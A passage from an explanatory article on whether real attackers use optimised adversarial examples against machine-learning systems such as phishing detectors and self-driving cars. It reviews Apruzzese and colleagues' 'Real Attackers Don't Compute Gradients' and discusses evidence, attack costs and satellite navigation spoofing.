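Satellite navigation spoofing attacks send false signals to a receiver, which then correctly calculates a false position from them, so they don't need to exploit a weakness in a neural network. Digital signatures can help because the satellite operator can sign its messages. Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages since July 2025, though signatures can't stop an attacker from jamming the real signal.

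### Whether real attackers optimise

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and by early 2023 had found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had found hard to classify. One month produced about 9,000 such pages, and most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

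Their evidence comes mostly from phishing and spam, where an attacker can send thousands of messages and see what gets through. A roadside attacker gets fewer attempts and less feedback, which makes guessing less effective but optimisation harder too. The argument about cost applies in both settings, since a vandal can simply cover a stop sign, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out.

Apruzzese and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. Attack papers usually count queries to the model, but in one anti-phishing contest, the winning team used the fewest queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used almost twice as many and submitted first. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. A feasibility test that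 records working hours and equipment costs would supply the information needed for an ISO/SAE 21434 rating.

Other reviews support the main point made by Apruzzese and colleagues, though not all of them are independent. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published "real-world" attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, even against production systems. It is unclear who would want to repeat such attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, so it isn't an independent search for that evidence.

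The empty search result suggests that optimised attacks were not a common, recognised cause of harm by early 2023. It can't show that nobody had tried one. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". A car that misses a stop sign may leave the same evidence whether the cause was an adversarial sticker or glare. If 20 such attacks had happened and investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each one, the probability that none would appear in any database would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

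Few cars drive themselves, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence about the risk when many do. If cars kept their raw sensor data after an unexplained stop or a missed sign, investigators could check whether an adversarial pattern or signal caused it, and a continued absence of known attacks would be stronger evidence that the risk is low.
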